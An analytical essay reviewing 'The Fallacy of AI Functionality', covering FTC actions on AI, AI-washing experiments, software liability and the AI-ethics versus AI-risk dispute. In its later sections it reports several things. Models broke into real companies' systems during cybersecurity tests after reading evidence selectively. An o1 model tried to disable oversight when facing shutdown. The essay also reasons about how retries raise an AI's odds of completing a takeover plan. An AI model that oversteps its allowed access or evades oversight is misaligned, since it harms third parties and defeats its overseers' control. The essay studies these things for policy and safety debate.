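On 22 December 2025 the FTC set aside one of its Operation AI Comply orders, as Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reported. The 2024 order had banned Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant that could produce detailed customer reviews, from offering any service that generates reviews. The withdrawal was the agency's first action to implement the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. In the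 FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the commissioners objected that the original complaint hadn't alleged that anyone published a false review, and said that the tool had legitimate uses.

Rytr's product worked, and the complaint was about what customers might do with it. In the same order, the commissioners said they would keep acting against companies that deceive people about what their AI can do, and cited DoNotPay. This somewhat supports the paper's argument that claims about failure are harder to dismiss than other claims about harm. One withdrawn order is weak evidence, but the commission kept the distinction after a change of administration and despite a policy of removing burdens on AI companies.

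In 2026 the FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for information about possible consumer protection violations, a spokesperson confirmed, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News, which cited the first report of the subpoenas, Curi (2026), *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

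These demands for information don't establish that anyone broke the law. If the FTC brings a case, deception would probably be easier to prove than unfairness, because a misleading promise about safeguards fits the test as well as a false accuracy figure does. To prove unfairness, the FTC would have to show actual or likely injury to consumers, which it found missing from the Rytr complaint. "The Fallacy of AI Functionality" presented these powers as a response to products that don't work, but the FTC is now also using them to investigate companies whose products are very capable.

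### Whether claims about AI mislead buyers

Deception law depends on claims affecting consumers. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026) reports an experiment on how much claims about AI raise expectations. In it, 28 students used the same ordinary computer mouse under three descriptions. They heard in one round that the mouse had no special support, in another that machine learning would correct jerky movements and speed up long ones, and in a third that AI would adjust the cursor using signals from a sensor under their left hand. Both AI features were fake, and the researchers staged a small setup error to make one of them more believable.

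Before each round, the students rated how well they expected to do compared with the other setups, from 1 (worse) to 7 (better). The average was 3.61 for the plain mouse, 5.57 for the "predictive" mouse and 5.64 for the one with the sensor. Each student then made a total of 675 clicks on targets of different sizes and distances. On a combined measure of speed and accuracy they scored 5.54, 5.57 and 5.60 bits per second, and they missed 9.0, 8.2 and 9.0 percent of the targets. None of these differences in performance was statistically significant. Ratings of workload and usability didn't reliably differ either.

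In interviews, however, students described the "predictive" mouse as smoother, faster and more intuitive, and nobody suspected a trick even when the researchers asked about deception. This matters for enforcement because buyers who believe a useless feature helped them won't complain about it.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the word "AI", because the students also got a detailed account of how each feature would help. A similar account of a better optical sensor might have raised their expectations just as much, but this wasn't tested. The sample was also small and consisted almost entirely of students in technical fields. Still, real advertisements make detailed promises too, so the result is relevant to whether such promises are material.

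Public enforcement matters less if sellers fear for their reputations. Dickinson (2025), in *Consumer Rights and Algorithms*, argues that reputation and the threat of private lawsuits are the main deterrents to deception, and that government enforcement is useful where sellers know much more than buyers or where suing costs too much. But false claims to use AI may do little damage to a company's reputation. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025), in *AI-washing*, asked 401 Americans about a fictional health insurer. Participants judged the insurer no more harshly when they learned it had falsely claimed to use AI than when its claim was true, but they did judge it more harshly when they learned it had falsely denied using AI. I expect people would react more strongly to a false claim if they had paid for a product because of its AI, which few people do when they choose health insurance.

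### Liability for software since 2022

The paper's statement that defective software had never led to a products liability verdict was doubtful even in 2022. In *Bookout v. Toyota* (2013), an Oklahoma jury found Toyota liable for a fatal crash after the plaintiffs' experts blamed the software that controlled the car's throttle. The statement is easier to defend if it covers only software sold on its own, and Raji and colleagues expected fewer problems with software inside a physical product.

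A much larger verdict came in August 2025, in *Benavides v. Tesla*. A driver using Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver's attention, reached for a dropped phone, and the car hit a parked vehicle in Florida. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the parked vehicle. The jury found Tesla one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Neither victim had bought anything from Tesla, so products liability can protect bystanders well when the injury is physical.

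Lawsuits over chatbots raise the harder question of whether software on its own is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the app's design to go ahead, but not those over the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

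Raji and colleagues predicted that courts' reluctance would matter less as people recognized the concrete harms AI causes. So far this looks right for cases of death or injury. But these cases don't help someone who loses wages, a tax refund or a home because of a false accusation, since the obstacle there is the economic loss rule.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product, whether it runs on a device or online. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Injured people don't have to prove that the maker was at fault. If they show that an obvious malfunction during normal use caused the damage, the court must presume that the product was defective. This presumption, which the maker can try to rebut, is much like the American malfunction doctrine.

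The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover purely economic loss or discrimination, so a European wrongly accused of benefit fraud would gain little from it unless the accusation made them ill. The European Commission had also proposed a companion law to make it easier to sue over harm from AI when someone was at fault, but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

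### Measures inside organizations

Lawsuits mostly come after the harm, so Raji and colleagues also recommend practices that could prevent it. They borrow many of these from functional safety, the engineering discipline of preventing harm when a system fails to perform correctly.

An internal audit can include failure-mode analysis, in which engineers go through a system part by part before launch and list how each part could fail, what would happen next and how anyone would notice. For MiDAS, one entry might have been "the claimant never receives the questionnaire". The effect would be a finding of fraud against an honest person, and nothing in the software would detect the mistake. Someone with no knowledge of machine learning could see that this needs fixing. Aviation engineers also use hazard analysis to decide how much checking each function needs, with the strictest requirements where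 a failure could kill people.

Certification means checking a product against an agreed standard. Raji and colleagues suggest existing safety standards as templates, such as ISO 26262 for cars and DO-178C for aircraft software. These are easier to apply to a braking system than to a general-purpose model, because engineers can specify in advance what the brakes should do.

Buyers can also set performance requirements in their contracts and monitor a system after deployment. An agency could require a vendor to report its system's rate of false accusations on past cases, then track how many of the system's findings agency staff overturn. These measures are probably the cheapest way to protect people who have no contract with the vendor. But they depend on the buyer caring about those people, and a buyer can gain from a system's errors, as Michigan's agency did when MiDAS's false findings brought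 it money.

Raji and colleagues argue that voluntary measures are no substitute for regulation. Companies have a conflict of interest when they judge their own products, and they rarely publish the results of internal audits. Raji and colleagues note that companies set many aviation standards together without active government involvement. But manufacturers still need a regulator's approval before an airliner can carry passengers.

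AI companies still rely heavily on voluntary promises. In late September 2026, technology leaders signed a self-regulatory AI accord at the White House. News of the FTC's investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic came one day later (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*).

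## The dispute over hype between AI ethics and AI risk

People who work on the dangers of AI fall roughly into two communities, though many fit neither well. The AI-ethics community works mainly on harms that AI causes now, such as discrimination and wrongful decisions. The AI-risk community works mainly on catastrophic harm from highly capable AI, including loss of human control over it. Raji and colleagues wrote from the AI-ethics side and devoted three sentences to the AI-risk community's central fear.

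"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" called it "extremely premature" to worry about an AI so intelligent that humans lose control of it. It argued that people who fear developers will give AI the wrong objective presume that the industry can get AI to carry out any clearly stated objective. It added that if the danger is that AI will work too well, "it is a necessary precondition that it works at all".

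### The precondition argument

Set out as premises, the argument is roughly this:

1. Humans could lose control of an AI only if it worked extremely well.
2. An AI that works extremely well must at least work.
3. Deployed AI systems often do not work.
4. So it is too early to worry about losing control.

The second premise is true by definition. The third is plausible for many products, although the paper's 283 cases can't show how often systems fail. Even so, the conclusion follows only if a danger deserves little attention until its preconditions are in place. People don't usually accept this about other dangers; for example, cities build flood defenses in dry years.

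Raji and colleagues also call such fears "wishful worries". Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) credits the phrase to the historian David C. Brock, who meant "problems that it would be nice to have". That description fits the worry that AI doctors will be so good that nobody trains human ones, but not the fear of losing control of AI.

### Two senses of "working"

If functionality means doing what people built a system to do, an AI that escapes human control isn't working. Many people in the AI-risk community see it this way. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an influential research agenda by Dario Amodei and colleagues, defined an accident as a case in which a system built for a particular task produced harmful and unexpected results. The International AI Safety Reports also classify both reliability failures and loss of control as malfunctions.

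The first premise therefore uses "working" in another sense, to mean able to reach difficult goals, whoever chose them. A guard dog that attacks its owner has failed as a guard dog, but it is still able to attack.

Raji and colleagues could reply by restating the argument in terms of capability, saying that an AI can't take control from people if it lacks the skills to do so. That is true, but then a broken product is evidence against the danger only if it broke for lack of capability and was among the most capable systems of its time. MiDAS was a set of logic trees, so its failure is not evidence of what the best AI of 2013 could do, let alone later systems.

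### Unreliable systems that do harm

A system can also be unreliable at one task and dangerous at another. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them online.

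In several runs, the models treated the real internet as a simulation despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. In another incident, a model recognized that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed the company was part of the exercise. The models made these basic errors and still did real damage.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. After further tests, it concluded that the models had interpreted evidence selectively, in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing the task. It found no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempts to evade oversight, so the incidents fell well short of the loss of control that the AI-risk community fears. They also fit the paper's category of missing safety features, since Anthropic believes that properly isolating the tests would have prevented all four. Anthropic adds that the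 models should behave appropriately when other protections fail.

The best reply to this objection is that unreliability would help protect against an AI takeover. Taking control from humanity is much harder than one break-in because it would require an AI to succeed at many things in a row. If a plan has 100 steps and fails when any step fails, an AI that gets each step right 95 percent of the time would complete the plan about 0.6 percent of the time.

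But a second chance can remove this protection. If the AI can detect a failed step and gets one more independent try, the same 95 percent success rate per step gives it about a 78 percent chance of completing the plan. These numbers are invented, and some failures would alert people or be impossible to undo. The runs in the Anthropic incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, and at least one model found another route after its first failed.

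### Warnings about future systems

Most warnings about losing control of AI concern systems that don't exist yet. Häggström (2024), a mathematician who sympathizes mostly with the AI-risk side, gives the basic case in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*. A machine could be vastly better than humans at the skills needed to take over the world, people could build one in the not-too-distant future, and it could have goals that conflict with human welfare unless developers prevent this. The case doesn't depend on any current product working, so a tenant-screening tool that mixes up two people's records is no evidence against any of these claims.

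Raji and colleagues did say "premature", however, and a true warning can still come too early to be useful. Whether a warning is too early depends on how far off the danger is compared with how long people need to prepare. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of large language models, doubts that AI with human-level general abilities is close. But in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, he calls for work on a global AI treaty to start immediately, because treaties tend to take a decade.

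The time available also looks shorter than it did in 2022, when the paper described it as uncontroversial that loss of control was far off. Häggström notes that a leading 2020 forecast put the median date for transformative AI three decades away, and that by 2024 many estimates were under ten years. According to the *June 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR, a research organization that tests AI systems' abilities and dangers, AI agents have since become able to recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, including some that would take humans weeks.

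An AI system can do well on tests and still be of little use in practice, and an agency can still buy terrible software. This defends the paper's main argument about deployed products, but not the precondition argument. The AI that decides someone's benefits may be a different kind of system from the AI that might escape control, so the first can be hopeless while the second is worth worrying about.

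### What is left of the argument

The capability version remains true, but it has the opposite practical implication. If limited capability keeps the risk low, people need to put other protections in place before capability improves.

People can also assess the risk from particular models instead of relying on a general claim about AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of misalignment risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic's own August 2026 report raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The low rating is some reason for calm about present models, though less than the earlier rating gave.

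### Fears of misuse

Raji and colleagues similarly criticize discussion of misuse. They accept that malicious people using language models to spread misinformation is a credible threat, but say discussion of it centers on "hyped narratives" about hyper-realistic content and neglects what the models can't do.

The precondition argument fits misuse poorly, because someone who wants to do harm can tolerate frequent failure. A scam that fooled one person in 1,000 would still have 1,000 victims after a million messages, although a sales assistant with the same success rate would be a bad product. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including influence campaigns, scams and fraud. These cases show that people try to misuse models, but not how much difference the models make.

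The paper's caution still holds on that point. A list of disrupted operations isn't evidence that the messages changed minds, and that evidence is needed to support fears of a machine that quietly steers what people believe, the kind of story Lee Vinsel calls criti-hype.

### Raji's other writing on safety

Raji's work doesn't reject AI safety as a subject. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024), a workshop paper written about four years before it appeared online, compares three problems from Amodei and colleagues' agenda with real failures.

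In 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while its operator was looking at a phone. This resembles what AI safety researchers call "absent supervision", in which nobody is in a position to correct the machine. But Uber's managers could review operators' behavior afterwards and rarely did so, and federal investigators blamed an "inadequate safety culture". A better algorithm for handling an absent supervisor would not have addressed that.

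Raji and Dobbe argued for a wider idea of safety, in which research covers mistakes in engineering practice, tests its theories against real cases, and considers everyone a system affects as well as what its designers intended. Their conclusion also gives a better reason than the precondition argument to call safety research premature, since researchers who theorize about systems they can't observe may prepare for the wrong failures. That reason is somewhat weaker now that companies can examine incidents like Anthropic's.

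After *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji emphasized the present more explicitly. In October 2023, after taking part in a Senate forum on AI alongside technology executives, Raji published an essay in The Atlantic titled *AI's Present Matters More Than Its Imagined Future*. But Raji also helped write the interim international safety report of 2024 and the full report of January 2025, both of which cover loss of control over AI.

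### Three claims in the public quarrel

The wider quarrel often merges three claims:

- Some deployed AI products fail.
- AI in general does not work.
- Warnings of catastrophe serve companies' marketing.

Raji and colleagues argue for the first claim. The linguist Emily Bender, who had earlier written with Raji, and the sociologist Alex Hanna go further in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (Scientific American, early 2024). They cite wrongful arrests and discrimination in housing and health care. They also compare large language models to "enormous Magic 8 Balls" with no ability to reason, and accuse companies of using imaginary dangers to misdirect regulators. Penguin's description of their book, *The AI Con*, combines all three claims in one paragraph.

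Only the first has held up well. The description of language models was already contested in 2024, and it is very hard to reconcile with agents that complete weeks of programming work.

Evidence for the marketing claim is mostly circumstantial. Tech Policy Press's *Artificial intelligence and the ever receding horizon of the future* notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed a 2023 statement about the risk of extinction soon after suggesting that EU regulation might drive the company out of Europe. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that talk of human-level AI makes its arrival seem inevitable and gives governments an excuse not to act.

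However, *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023) reports that more than 100 AI professors signed the same statement. Most professors don't sell chatbots. Warnings can also bring a company unwelcome attention, as the FTC's subpoenas over safety incidents suggest. In any case, we can't judge whether a warning is true from a company's motive for giving it.

A related complaint is that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms. Häggström describes two early studies that found no sign of this. One found that measures of attention and resources for AI ethics rose substantially during 2023, after warnings of extinction had been widely reported. The other was an experiment in which people became more supportive of tackling AI-ethics problems after reading about AI-safety concerns. The first study can't separate the effect of the warnings from that of ChatGPT's success, so the question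 is open.

Critics of present-day AI can also contradict themselves. *Two failure modes of emerging technologies* (Karpf, 2023) describes a student who was convinced that the data company Palantir is evil because it helps the military and police, and also that its products are no good. David Karpf, who taught the student, kept asking which complaint was the main one. The objection is to the targeting itself if the software finds targets accurately, and to innocent people being on the list if it doesn't. Both objections can be valid for different products or uses, but they call for different remedies.

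### "Fake and sucks" or "real and dangerous"

In Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, published in December 2024, the technology journalist Casey Newton divided AI's critics into those who believe that AI "is fake and sucks" and those who believe that it is "real and dangerous". Newton sided with the second group, citing ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users and a list of useful applications. Another piece of evidence was an OpenAI test in which the company's o1 model tried to disable an oversight mechanism 5 percent of the time when the test made it appear that the model was being monitored and would be shut down for pursuing its goal.

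Newton associated the first camp with Marcus, but admitted that Marcus didn't exactly hold its view. Marcus called the division a false dichotomy, because an overrated or stupid AI can still be dangerous. For example, a model that makes things up could help choose military targets. Marcus added that nobody should risk humanity's survival on the assumption that language models have stopped improving.

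Benjamin Riley, who writes about AI and education, replied in Cognitive Resonance's *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* He sorted skeptics into eight groups, from cognitive scientists to critics of AI art, and considered whether the members of each group think AI is fake or sucks. His answer was no for seven groups and "kind of" for the eighth, a "neo-Luddite" group of mostly journalists. He relied on personal knowledge of the skeptics rather than a survey.

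None of the three discusses *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*. Newton's criticism would not apply to it, since someone can think that many AI products fail and also that AI is real and dangerous. The criticism applies better to the precondition argument, in which current failures are a reason not to worry about future systems that work.

In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) describe stereotypes of the two communities in order to challenge them. They suggest that much of the conflict comes from a factual disagreement over how likely uncontrollable AI is. They also record a complaint from the AI-risk side that its opponents use pejoratives instead of arguments. Two of their examples, "criti-hype" and "wishful worries", appear in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*.

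### Measuring the divide

Two studies have tried to measure how separate the communities are. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 relevant papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They classed authors as pure safety, pure ethics or mixed, based on the keywords in their papers. They report that 83.1 percent of collaborations among authors with at least two papers stayed within one community. If authors in the two pure groups were paired at random, about half of collaborations would.

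That percentage leaves out a lot of people. Roytburg and Miller give separate figures of 73.5 percent for safety and 68.2 percent for ethics, and these produce 83.1 percent overall if the count excludes every mixed author. But 51 percent of the authors in the network were mixed. (A single keyword from the other field could make someone mixed, so this probably overstates how many people work in both.)

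They also call the links between the fields fragile, because the best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58.0 percent of the shortest paths between the fields. When they randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the figure was still 52.9 percent, so most of this concentration doesn't depend on who works in which field. Their finding that the fields are far apart is more convincing, because chains of up to five co-authorships connect 16.9 percent of safety-ethics pairs, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels are shuffled.

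Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined what AI ethics and AI safety papers say about each other's field. They collected 3,555 papers, about half from each field, and had a language model score how far each one engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' concerns. The model classed 95.4 percent as disengaged. Of the rest, 72 set the two fields' concerns side by side, 59 tried to connect them, and 32 fell under "radical confrontation", 26 of them from AI ethics and 6 from AI safety.

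The researchers checked 272 of the classifications. Their initial agreement with the model was modest, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The figures rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the later figures are less independent. "Disengaged" is also a harsh word for a paper on a topic such as a fairness metric, which may have no reason to discuss loss of control.

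Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite the claim in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that fears of losing control presume working systems as an example of rejecting the other field's framing outright. This fairly describes the three sentences, but not the paper as a whole. Among the 163 papers that weren't disengaged, about three quarters of those from each field raised questions about what evidence a safety claim needs, including whether tests measure what they are supposed to. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh consider this the largest opportunity for the two fields to work together.
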